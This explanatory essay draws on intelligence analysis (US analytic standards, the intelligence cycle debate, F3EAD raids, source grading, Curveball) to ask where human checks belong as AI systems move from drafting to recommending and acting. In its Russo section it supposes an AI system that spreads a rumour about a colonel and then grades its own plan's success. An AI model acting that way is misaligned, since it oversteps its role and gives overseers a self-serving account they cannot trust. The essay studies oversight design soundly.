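# What intelligence analysis teaches about overseeing AI systems that move from analysis to action

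## How intelligence analysis works and where AI has entered it

Intelligence analysis turns incomplete, often secret information into judgments for mostly policymakers, military commanders and police. They can rarely check those judgments firsthand. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst with the pen name Martin calls this a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and to interpret what it observes. For example, a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations, so an intelligence officer recruits someone who does.

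People now delegate the same work to AI systems, which gather documents, summarise them, draw conclusions and sometimes carry out the next step. Anyone relying on such a system is in roughly the same position as ministers and generals relying on their intelligence services, so the services' long experience, including their failures, is worth studying.

### From a rumour to a decision

In an invented case, a foreign ministry wants to know whether the army is about to seize power in a country where the ministry has an embassy. A case officer, whose job is to recruit and run human sources, meets a supply clerk from a barracks near the capital. The clerk reports that the colonel has cancelled all leave and that fuel trucks have come three nights in a row. The officer writes this up, adds a note on how the clerk would know and whether the clerk's earlier tips proved accurate, and cables the report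 home.

An analyst at headquarters reads the cable alongside satellite photographs, the local press and an old study of the colonel's quarrel with the president. It is the season for military exercises, which would explain the fuel, but the analyst still concludes that a coup attempt within two weeks is likely and sends the minister a page with the reasons. The minister, who like the analyst has never met the clerk, can wait or bring the embassy's families home, which would be expensive and would offend the president if nothing happened.

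An assessment is a judgment, drawn from incomplete evidence, about what is true or will happen, such as "a coup attempt is likely." A decision is a commitment to do something, such as "fly the families home." Two ministers can accept the same assessment and decide differently because one is more worried about a diplomatic row. US intelligence agencies have made this distinction a rule. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, says their role is to inform decisions and that they make no policy recommendations.

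Tradecraft, in this setting, means the working methods and standards by which analysts handle sources, reason and report. (In spy fiction the word covers dead drops and disguises, and collectors still use it that way.)

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle with five stages. In direction, the minister's office asks its question and managers decide which sources to use. Collection gathers information through case officers, satellites or intercepted phone calls. In processing, people translate the clerk's words, decrypt the call and label the photographs so that an analyst can use them. In analysis, someone works out what the material means and how confident they can be about it. Dissemination gets the result to the people who need it in time for them to use it, and their next question restarts the cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in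 the CIA's journal, names only the last four stages, and critics have long objected that real work seldom follows this order. The names are still useful for identifying where something went wrong.

### The American standards and why they exist

Two failures led to the rules that US analysts now work under. US agencies failed to put together the warnings before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Then, in an October 2002 estimate, they jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

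The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which Congress passed in December 2004, required ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and in keeping with proper tradecraft. McMahon (2024), in a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the law to the findings of two commissions, one on September 11 and one on weapons of mass destruction. Only the September 11 commission's findings could have influenced the law, because the weapons commission did not report until 2005. The weapons commission's findings could have influenced the standards that ODNI wrote afterwards.

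Those standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which dates from 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with small amendments since. Its five analytic standards follow the statute almost word for word. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine tradecraft standards, which spell out what Congress had left as "proper analytic tradecraft". Under these, an analyst should:

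1. describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain uncertainty, using a fixed scale of probability words for likelihood;
3. keep the underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives, meaning other hypotheses that might explain the facts or other ways events might go;
5. show why the matter is relevant to the customer and address its implications;
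6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how the judgment has changed since earlier reports, or that it has not;
8. make accurate judgments and assessments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

Some items on the list, such as the third, are quite demanding, even though they sound like ordinary good manners in writing. In ICD 203 an assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions together. In the coup case, the clerk's report of cancelled leave is information. The idea that the colonel would not cancel leave for a mere exercise is an assumption, and the warning depends almost entirely on it. An analyst who follows the directive has to state that assumption openly and explain what happens to the conclusion if it is false. The minister can then ask the embassy's defence attaché whether colonels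 in that country cancel leave before every exercise. If they do, the warning loses most of its support.

The fifth item is close to the boundary between assessing and deciding. Analysts should address factors that affect "opportunities for action", but they do not make recommendations. An analyst may therefore write that the airport would probably close within hours of a coup, but the minister decides whether to charter aircraft.

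Nobody can grade the eighth item, accuracy, until events have run their course, and this matters a good deal for AI. A reviewer who has the report and its sources can grade most of the list on the day of publication, for example by checking whether the report describes its sources. Each agency has to run its own programme of reviews against the standards, and ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products from across the agencies and interviews senior customers. These reviewers mostly see how well analysts have shown their work, which is worth knowing, but an analyst can do that well and still be wrong. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that the standards could decay into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise".

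### Where AI has come in

On April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American organisation that works on technology and national security.

It is unclear how much of the report AI produced, because the published accounts disagree. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says AI generated the report, without further detail. The host's own summary, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". If an analyst chose the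 question, picked the sources and edited the text, the report was ordinary analysis with faster drafting, but if nobody did, the reader was relying on a process that involved no person. The more cautious accounts, from Government Executive and SCSP, don't mention who checked the text before it went out, so it would be rash to treat the episode as proof that the CIA has automated analysis.

Ellis said the CIA intends to put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They are to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards and flag trends for people to investigate. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Government Executive quotes Ellis as saying. That is hard to reconcile with having the tool help draft key judgments, since a key judgment is a report's main conclusion and drafting it is a fair part of the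 thinking. It is also awkward for an assistant to grade a draft it helped write. Such a tool could well catch a missing source description or an unclear probability word, but it has no special way of telling whether a source such as the clerk at the barracks was lying.

Ellis added that CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps using tools, such as searching a database, running a program or sending a message, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions.

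John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, returned to the subject on June 30 in a speech published as Ratcliffe (2026), *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. He spoke mostly about speed and gave no news of the coworkers or the AI-generated report. Buying new technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, and the goal is now to complete most purchases within six. Ratcliffe also insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". Other services are moving in the same direction. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, predicted in September that AI would make tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". There is less evidence for Britain. Privacy International's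 *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the UK agencies are probably using AI to summarise, translate and profile, but the campaign group had to infer much of this from practice in other countries and from what the tools can do.

The American rules are recent. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves staff responsible for any analysis or decision they base on AI. They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI system's findings or recommendations. Anyone who receives data that AI has produced or substantially influenced should be told, for instance through a watermark, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must also design their AI so that staff can still meet the standards in ICD 203. ODNI tied the directive's risk rules to NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum. President Trump rescinded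 and replaced that memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) noted that the replacement does not directly settle how much human involvement the use of AI requires.

### Drafting, recommending, acting

ICD 505 takes its definition of AI from a US statute, which describes a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". For human analysts, the same government separates predictions from recommendations and decisions, but its definition of AI includes all three. It therefore helps to distinguish three degrees of delegation, which the coup case can illustrate.

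An AI system that drafts would read the clerk's cable, the photographs and the press, then write the page on the likelihood of a coup. Its mistakes are still confined to the text, and an analyst with access to the sources can check the page against them before sending it on, though it is less certain that the analyst will. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

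An AI system that recommends would add that the ministry should fly the families out by Thursday. To recommend this, it has to weigh the danger against the cost and the diplomatic offence, which was the minister's job, and choose which options to mention. A minister who sees only "evacuate" and "do nothing" may never think of quietly moving the families to a hotel near the airport. Whoever checks the recommendation therefore has to ask what goal it served and which options were left out, as well as whether the facts behind it are right.

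An AI system that acts would charter the aircraft and message the families, so how people control it matters a great deal. With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the system proceeds, so the messages wait until a duty officer has read them. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The duty officer could still cancel the aircraft, perhaps for a fee, but two hundred people would already have read a message telling them to pack. The Pentagon has been moving towards the second arrangement. Insurance Journal, citing Bloomberg News, reported that under the Pentagon's revised principles AI would initiate action while people monitor it, whereas until now people have taken the first step.

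A system's degree does not reliably show how dangerous it is. A false draft that goes straight to a thousand readers may do more harm than an automatic hotel booking that anyone can cancel. A system can also move from one degree to another. Grunspan and colleagues describe a possible future in three phases, in which AI begins as a tool that automates routine work, becomes a collaborator, and finally becomes a "strategic partner" that by itself detects and exploits chances to influence an adversary. People keep oversight and make the final decisions, though teams of people and machines also act without referring each decision upwards. The article is a proposal by two CIA strategists and a retired officer, and the agency has not adopted it as policy. It is already easy to picture a system outside espionage that combines analysis and action. A bank's fraud agent that reads transactions, judges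 that a customer's card has been stolen and freezes the account has collected, assessed, decided and acted, possibly in under a second.

The old chain had checks partly because different people did the work. The case officer had to write the clerk's story down for an analyst who might doubt it, and the analyst had to write a page that a minister could question. Each handover produced a document and a pause. A single AI system can do the same work without either. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, which welcomes the change, observes that with AI the handling of sources and the making of judgments "collapse into a single operation".

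At the April event, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, proposed a place for the human check. According to SCSP's summary, he said analysts should be free to experiment widely with AI as long as its unrefined output does not reach policymakers. That puts the check at dissemination, between the assessment and its reader, which works as long as there is a reader. When the same system goes on to recommend and then to act, someone has to decide again where to put the check: at the sources, the assessment, the recommendation, or just before the aircraft are booked, when there is the least time to ask about the clerk.

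## Why the intelligence cycle is a poor guide to placing checks

Most people who have studied the intelligence cycle think that material doesn't pass through its stages of direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination in order. Someone building an AI system could use the cycle to decide where to place human reviewers, with one between the part that gathers material and the part that assesses it, and another just before the result reaches a reader. This only works if the material passes through those points in that order.

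In *Understanding the Intelligence Cycle*, a volume of essays by scholars and former officials, Phythian (2013) calls the cycle a paradox because almost every course on intelligence opened with it, although it was never an accurate guide to the work. Arthur Hulnick, a contributor who spent 35 years in American intelligence, learned the cycle at the Air Force's intelligence school in 1957 and again when he joined the CIA in 1965, and forgot it both times. Late in his career, he found it in the pack he used for briefing the public. By then he thought it a fairly poor explanation of how the system worked, but he presented it as written because the agency expected him to.

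Michael Warner, a US Defense Department historian who wrote the book's first chapter, traces the phrase to a 1948 textbook, *Intelligence Is for Commanders*, by two officers teaching at the US Army's staff college. He suspects that a wartime instructor borrowed the idea from a psychology course, since psychologists of the time described thinking as a series of steps, from noticing things to combining what one knows about them. The guess is plausible, though nobody has identified the instructor. Either way, the diagram was a classroom aid and wasn't designed to show where mistakes are easiest to catch.

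Official versions of the cycle disagree on its stages. Wheaton (2011), in *Let's Kill The Intelligence Cycle*, found three variations on one page of the US Director of National Intelligence's website, one of which began with "management". NATO and Britain use four stages and count analysis as part of processing. A reviewer placed between processing and analysis would therefore be at the boundary between two stages in the United States but in the middle of a single stage in Britain.

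### The case against the cycle

Hulnick's 2006 article, *What's Wrong with the Intelligence Cycle*, started the present debate. He argued that decision-makers rarely tell collectors what to look for, that collection and analysis happen in parallel, and that officials don't wait for intelligence before making up their minds. He added that the cycle leaves out counter-intelligence, which protects a service against foreign spies and deception, and covert action, which secretly tries to change events abroad.

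In the coup case the minister asked the question, as in the textbook. More often, according to Hulnick, the services' own staff notice a gap in what they know and send collectors to fill it. Gill and Phythian, in their chapter of the 2013 book, add the example of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which reports to the Home Secretary but decides for itself whom to investigate. The law keeps that choice away from ministers so that they can't use the service for political ends. A reviewer who checked only whether the minister had approved the question would therefore miss the many questions that the services set themselves. An AI agent that writes its own search queries can likewise set itself dozens of questions in an afternoon.

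Collection and analysis overlap because analysts rarely start from nothing. They can read the newspapers and their own service's old reports before any secret report arrives, and a new secret usually changes their assessment only a little. Sometimes the analysis even comes first. Gill and Phythian cite Echelon, a system the United States and its allies used to intercept global communications, in which a "dictionary" of key words picked out messages for further investigation. Whoever chose the words had already judged what a suspicious message looks like. A reviewer who saw only the selected messages would not see those that a bad list had missed.

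In fast military work, the steps of the cycle don't happen in order. Rich Morris, an Australian naval officer, describes sensors that send data straight to the decision-maker on a shared display while analysts work on the same data. American joint doctrine changed to reflect this in 2012. Warner notes that a revised manual moved the cycle to an appendix and required that commanders and analysts get unanalysed combat information at the same time. The commander may then act before the analyst has worked out whether the information is true.

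None of this is a reason to keep collectors and analysts apart. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues had reviewed the intelligence on Iraq at the request of the CIA's director. In *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit* (2006), they wrote that collection too often drove analysis, partly because collectors and analysts were separate. Analysts who don't talk to collectors tend to write about whatever happens to be collected.

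Hulnick's point about officials who don't wait for the analysis is the most awkward one for anyone planning a final check on the written report. Gill and Phythian found no sign in policymakers' memoirs of the Iraq affair that the policymakers had waited for the analysis before forming a view, although in the same memoirs they blame the intelligence for misleading them. Dick Cheney, then US vice president, personally questioned analysts about Iraqi weapons. If the minister in the coup case has already decided on evacuation, a careful review of the analyst's page will improve the page but won't change the decision.

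Any review scheme that follows the cycle will have the same gaps. No stage includes checking whether the colonel has discovered the clerk and is feeding him false information, which is a counter-intelligence question. The cycle also leaves out what the service itself might do about the coup, beyond telling the minister. Gill and Phythian think it is artificial to exclude covert action when the same agencies carry it out by the same secret methods. They point out that collection can itself have effects, because people behave differently when they suspect someone is watching them.

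Gill and Phythian also ask where oversight belongs. When the intelligence cycle first came into use, policymakers did what little oversight there was. Democracies now expect legislators to do some of it from outside. Gill and Phythian want overseers to stay out of daily operations, because those who start helping to manage an agency can end up as its advocates. A human reviewer who sits in the team that built an AI system, and shares its deadlines, faces a similar risk.

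Several critics have proposed replacements for the cycle. Robert Clark, a former CIA analyst whom Phythian quotes as calling it "almost a theological concept", proposed a target-centric model in 2003. Collectors, analysts and customers all work on one shared picture of the target, adding what they know and taking what they need. In the coup case, that would be a common file on the colonel. The embassy's defence attaché could add that colonels there cancel leave before every exercise, and the analyst would see it that day instead of after publication. The drawback is that a wrong entry also reaches everyone at once, and there is no set point at which someone finishes the file and signs it. Gill and Phythian prefer a web, which links the activities to one another and to outside influences such as secrecy, political control and oversight. The web is more accurate, but it offers even less guidance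 on where to put a reviewer.

### What the defenders keep

A British team that rewrote the armed forces' intelligence doctrine between 2009 and 2011 ended up partly defending the cycle. Davies, Gustafson and Rigden, who worked on the rewrite, found that people were arguing about two different things, because some treated the cycle as a set of instructions for staff and others as an abstract account of what any inquiry involves. In the second sense, a scholar also follows the cycle when she decides what to find out, goes to the archive, makes sense of the documents and publishes, whether or not assistants do part of the work.

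If the intelligence cycle is read as an abstract model, much of the criticism of it does not apply. The Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry in the 1970s, looked for the cycle in the real agencies and could barely recognise it. Davies and colleagues liken this to comparing a programmer's flow chart with the thousands of lines of tangled code written from it. The two never look alike, but nobody concludes from this that the chart was wrong.

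Their solution keeps the four British functions of direction, collection, processing and dissemination but drops their fixed order. Any function can call on any other, like parts of a computer program. A collector who spots a threat nobody asked about can go straight to the decision-maker. A minister who finds a briefing inadequate can send the briefer back to the analyst, who goes back to the collector, so the cycle runs in reverse. Traditionalists complained that they couldn't find the cycle in the new diagram, so the team added it back, and most of the resistance faded. The doctrine came out in 2011 with the old circle round the edge, the network inside it and continuous review in the middle.

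Four functions make six pairs, and work can pass in either direction within each pair, so there are twelve possible handovers. The arrows of the traditional cycle cover four. A reviewer on every arrow would leave eight routes unwatched, including the one by which an alarming raw report reaches the minister directly. Some of the eight may be rare, but Davies and colleagues give examples of most of them, and senior officers who saw the network told the team they had worked this way throughout their careers.

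The team also noticed that each function contains the others. In the coup case, the officer who met the clerk planned the meeting, listened, judged how the clerk could know about the fuel trucks, and wrote a cable. The officer completed a whole cycle within "collection", so the cable already contained a judgment about the clerk before any analyst read it. The British included nested cycles in a draft but dropped them as too abstract for soldiers, though the idea describes the coup case rather well.

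The cycle still has uses. Morris accepts it as a way of teaching how the work should go but rejects it as a rule for doing it. Hulnick, who wants to replace the cycle, concedes that the diagram becomes "almost incomprehensible" as people add to it. Armies also need terms that everyone already knows, because their staff move from post to post.

The best argument for keeping the stages, at least for AI, is probably that they divide responsibility. If the families come home and no coup follows, investigators can ask whether the clerk lied, the translator slipped or the analyst claimed too much, and there is a person to answer each question. When one AI system has done all of it, they may be able to conclude only that "the system was wrong". Stage names are therefore useful headings in a system's log, even if the stages are poor places to put checks.

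### When intelligence and operations merged

American special operations forces in Iraq and Afghanistan carried out the fullest trial of working without the old handovers. They hunted insurgents in six steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate (F3EAD). *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008) gives an insider account of an early version that lacked the last step.

Finding a target means getting a starting point, such as an informer's tip or an intercepted call. Fixing it means establishing exactly where the person is, often by keeping aircraft with cameras overhead around the clock. Finishing means capturing or killing the person. Soldiers then exploit what they have gained by questioning prisoners and searching phones, papers and computers. Analysts use this material to work out who else belongs to the network, which gives the next starting point. Faint and Harris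 (2012), in *F3EAD*, argue for "disseminate" as a separate step because units that take sharing for granted tend to hoard what they learn.

Flynn and colleagues call exploitation and analysis the main effort, ahead of the raid. They normally preferred capture to killing because they could question captives. *F3EA*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, describes the change as a shift to "targeting to learn". The best-known target was Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. An air strike killed him after more than 600 hours of surveillance of his network.

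The task force eliminated the handovers because they were slow. Early in the war, an intelligence organisation might find and locate someone, a special operations unit would carry out the raid, and other units would question the prisoners and read the documents. Flynn and colleagues call a transfer like this between units an "organizational blink". The task force removed the blinks by putting everyone in one operations centre under one commander, with "no need to seek higher permissions". It could then act on a target within minutes of observing it.

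Some checks remained. An intercept could locate a phone without showing who held it, a camera could follow a car without identifying the driver, and an informer might know the plan but not the address, so the team needed its sources to confirm one another. Analysts and operators replayed footage together before deciding whether to raid. Someone who had watched the same house for days was probably better at this than a distant official. But everyone in the room worked for the same commander and towards the same raid. Faint and Harris add that units often skip or shorten steps to keep up with the "speed of war".

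Unlike a chain that ends in a written report, the method can also generate misleading evidence through its own mistakes. Suppose soldiers raid the wrong house and take the homeowner's phone. The homeowner and a known bomb-maker both ring the same garage. The garage owner now appears to have two links to the network, but one exists only because the soldiers raided the wrong house. If they raid the garage next, they'll come back with another phone. Each step may look sound to the people taking it, because the evidence in front of them is genuine.

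It is hard to say how often this happened. Flynn and colleagues write of hundreds of successful raids but give no figure for raids on the wrong house, and they were describing their own side's methods. They concede that such operations can't win a counter-insurgency, only buy time for a political settlement. Keith Dear, who has published on the targeting of insurgent leaders, commented under Faint and Harris's article that because the method can feed itself, it "continues to run and run even as it under-delivers". This is one reader's opinion, but it fits how the loop works. The method still has admirers, and Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025) relays an argument that its real value lies in fusing intelligence with operations.

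### Merging the stages with AI

A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief treats counter-terrorism as the model for redesigning the rest of intelligence around AI. It calls for a "flattened" cycle and cites 25 years of counter-terrorism as proof that the change isn't radical. The article argues that agencies no longer lack information but struggle to decide in time what matters. Under its proposal, collection and analysis would intertwine, processing would run largely by itself with humans on the loop, and dissemination would become a continuing conversation with policymakers.

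The article describes the old system as one in which "each handoff introduces control—and delays." That's a fair summary, but the article explains how to remove the delays much more clearly than it explains what would replace the control. It lists how to preserve rigour at machine speed among its open questions.

*Emergent Intelligence*, by Grunspan and colleagues, goes further. Its framework borrows from the "Team of Teams" approach of General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American special operations forces during the Iraq war, which explains why it resembles F3EAD. Collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time, and AI manages the flow of information between teams, so it has a large influence on who sees what. In the middle phase, AI would also "synthesize new data to fill gaps". This may only mean estimating a missing figure, but the estimate would then be stored alongside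 real reports, and a later reader might not be able to tell them apart.

It is hard to see how AI in the final phase can act on its own to influence adversaries while people still make the final decisions. If the system exploits an opening by itself, people must have decided earlier, by giving some kind of general permission, and the article does not explain what that permission would cover. It does stress that the whole scheme depends on substantial advances in AI and needs research first.

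There is a precedent for giving permission in advance. Warner pointed out in 2013 that a cyberattack can be over before any commander has time to think, and he quoted US Air Force doctrine that such cases may require predetermined rules. A person can still check a rule before anything happens, but nobody can check in advance whether the situation that triggers it will be the one it was written for.

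Some critics who want to scrap the cycle would still leave judgment to people. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable record of every judgment behind it. The system would sort and flag incoming material, and the analyst would accept the result, challenge it or add context. The practitioners keep judgment with people because a model's account of its own reasoning isn't a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. Their design moves the check from the boundary between stages into each judgment, which seems a better place for it if analysts have time to do it properly. They admit that they haven't yet proved the approach over a long track record.

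### Why analysts stayed out of policy

The sharpest objection to *Emergent Intelligence* is about purpose rather than speed. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, argues that *Emergent Intelligence* blurs the line between analysing a situation and advocating a response. He accepts AI that improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions, but worries about "mission creep", in which AI becomes the reason for redefining intelligence as a means of intervention and influence. He bases his argument on the American rules against recommending policy and shaping analysis for advocacy.

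The principle is older than those rules. Sherman Kent, whose book on strategic intelligence taught many of America's post-war analysts their work, held that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know what matters to them, but not so close as to lose objectivity. People who have recommended a plan want it to work, and that influences how they read the next report. Leaving decisions to elected governments also serves democracy, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly but cannot remove an analyst.

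In practice, the separation has never been complete. Morris observes that military analysts pass their work up a chain of command, that the risk of political bias grows with each level, and that the senior official who briefs it is routinely exposed to political influence. Under the American standards, analysts are supposed to address opportunities for action. Agencies such as the CIA have also carried out covert action for decades, so Russo's objection can't simply be that an intelligence service is trying to influence events.

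His objection is much stronger against a single system that does both jobs. Suppose an AI system judges that a rumour about the colonel's debts would split his officers, and spreads it. A week later it reads intercepted messages in which officers discuss the debts, and reports that the split is under way. The messages are real, but they show only that the rumour has spread, and the system is judging whether its own plan worked. A separate analyst might make the same mistake if nobody mentioned the rumour, so separation only helps when the analyst also knows what the service has done.

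David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, describes the general problem in his chapter of the 2013 book. Whether Iran will build a nuclear weapon within five years depends partly on the success of other countries' efforts to stop it. The analyst therefore has to give the government an honest judgment of its own policy. This is difficult even for an analyst who has a secure job and no part in making the policy.

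### What a handover actually does

If merging the stages is risky, one response is to keep them and give each to a separate AI agent. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, tried this as a weekend project. The attraction was that agents might work quickly through structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to expose weak reasoning. These techniques are very slow for people because a trained group has to work through them together. Dimyanoglu concluded that AI apparently cannot do intelligence analysis.

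One person's weekend of work can't show that the design is hopeless, and better models or more careful engineering might well change the result. But separate agents alone may not restore the old checks. The analyst who read the case officer's cable had different training, different worries and a different boss. Five agents running on the same model may share the same blind spots, and the fifth may find the first one's mistake as convincing as the first did. The four handovers between them might then not work as independent checks.

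A handover between people brings a written page, a second reader and a pause, whether or not the intelligence cycle describes the work accurately. It would still do so if the stages had other names or came in another order.

Handovers can also hide errors. Gill and Phythian warn that once information from a weak source gets into a government product, readers easily lose sight of the source's limits. In the coup case, the clerk's "I think the leave was cancelled" may become "leave has been cancelled" in the cable and "the cancellation of leave" in the analyst's page. A reviewer at the last boundary sees no sign of doubt and so no reason to stop the claim. Reviews at stage boundaries therefore miss errors that bypass those boundaries, as well as errors that the handovers have hidden.

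Nobody knows how many errors the old handovers caught, because neither their critics nor the people who removed them counted. Flynn and colleagues mostly measured success by speed and completed raids. Since the only thing anyone recorded about the handovers was the delay, it would be unwise either to conclude that they did nothing useful or to rebuild them all around an AI system in the hope that they work.

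Warner offers a better starting point, though he was writing about surprise attacks, not AI. He asked when the whole process is likely to fail, whereas most studies of failed warnings look for the weak link in collection, analysis or the decision. He found that American warning failures since 1940 cluster in a few situations: an opponent under pressure who wants to shock, a dictator whose plans are secret or still unmade, and a hidden weapons programme. In each, somebody is actively concealing something. He compares the right response to that of a driver who watches for ice when the road is damp and the temperature drops below freezing.

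For AI, this would mean that the amount of human review depends on the situation as well as the stage. A system summarising harvest figures that nobody has a motive to fake can run with light supervision from start to finish. The coup case needs much closer supervision from the choice of question onwards, because the colonel has strong reason to hide what he is doing and may know about the clerk.

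## Checking where a claim came from

The minister in the coup case has a page of conclusions and has never met the clerk. If the clerk made up the report of cancelled leave, careful reasoning at headquarters won't correct the conclusions based on it. Intelligence services therefore try to record each claim's provenance, meaning where the information came from and what people did to it on the way.

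### What American analysts have to disclose

The first of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a companion directive, gives the details. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote gives the producer, the date and enough detail to find the document, and it should point to the most original source that is fit to use. An analyst who read about the fuel trucks in a colleague's summary should cite the clerk's cable instead.

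An endnote helps a reader find the source but is little help in deciding whether to believe it. For that, ICD 206 requires a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality. The descriptor can cover the source's access to the information, motives and possible bias, whether anyone has tested the source, and the chance that an opponent is deceiving the collector. The clerk's descriptor might read "a supply clerk who sees the fuel records but heard about the leave from a friend".

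ODNI also "strongly encourages" a source summary statement, which covers all the sources together. It should explain which sources matter most to the main judgments and which really corroborate each other. This item is the most likely to stop a reader from mistaking one source for several, so it's odd that ODNI lets analysts leave it out.

Under other parts of ICD 203, analysts should address critical gaps in their information and explain how those gaps affect their certainty. If cloud hid the barracks every time the satellite passed, the analyst should tell the minister so in the report.

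Some of ICD 206's practical provisions suit AI well. An agency that cites something changeable, such as a web page, has to keep a copy, normally for at least a year. But in a crisis, an agency can send out an assessment without its sourcing and add it up to 30 days later. The late sourcing completes the archive, but it doesn't help a minister who flew the families home in the first week. An AI agent could book the flight within a minute, which leaves even less time to check. In December 2024, ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, as Federal News Network reported.

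### Grading the source and the story

NATO forces use a much shorter description, which British naval intelligence devised during the Second World War. A letter grades the source's reliability and a number grades the information's credibility, so a report might be marked B2. The table lists the labels and how likely, on average, 37 US Army captains thought a report was to be true if it carried only that letter or number. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes the experiment.

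| Source | Average chance | Information | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: cannot be judged | none | 6: cannot be judged | none |

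Sources and information are graded on two scales because an honest person can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth. Graders are supposed to judge the two separately but mostly don't. In an earlier Army field exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or B2, and 74% were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to be right. But if three quarters of the reports have the same grade, readers can't use it to choose between them. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about half the time when grading the information, and a flow chart didn't help.

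Samet studied how readers interpret the grades. The captains answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. Each captain's answers were fairly consistent, and the captains largely agreed on which combinations of ratings were better, but they disagreed widely about how much better. For a "not usually reliable" source, their estimates of the chance that the report was true ranged from 15% to 70%. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent, as the Army manual told them to.

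More recently, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated hypothetical reports that carried these grades. Both scales affected their ratings, about equally on most measures. A larger group from the general public, most of whom had never seen the scales, responded in much the same way. Training apparently adds little to how people read the grades, though the test did not include the reports' content, which analysts would normally have.

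The top credibility grade, "confirmed by other sources", has its own problem. Samet asked what should happen when a few sources confirm one another's highly improbable story. If they all heard it from the same person, the story gets the top grade without any independent confirmation.

### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who fled to Europe in the late 1990s and claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Germany's intelligence service controlled and questioned him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which summarised the weapons commission's findings. The Germans passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's collector of human intelligence, which sent almost 100 of his reports around the US agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not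 let the Americans question him, saying he would refuse to talk to them.

Nobody on the American side took full responsibility for checking him. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and thought validating him was the analysts' job. The analysts found that his story was technically possible and fitted what they already believed, but they couldn't establish from their desks whether he had ever worked where he claimed.

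Doubts about Curveball began early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him. He appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reported that no other US intelligence official met him before the war. In early 2001 the Germans called him "out of control" and couldn't find him. That year, satellite images showed a wall at one site blocking the route his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool them. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

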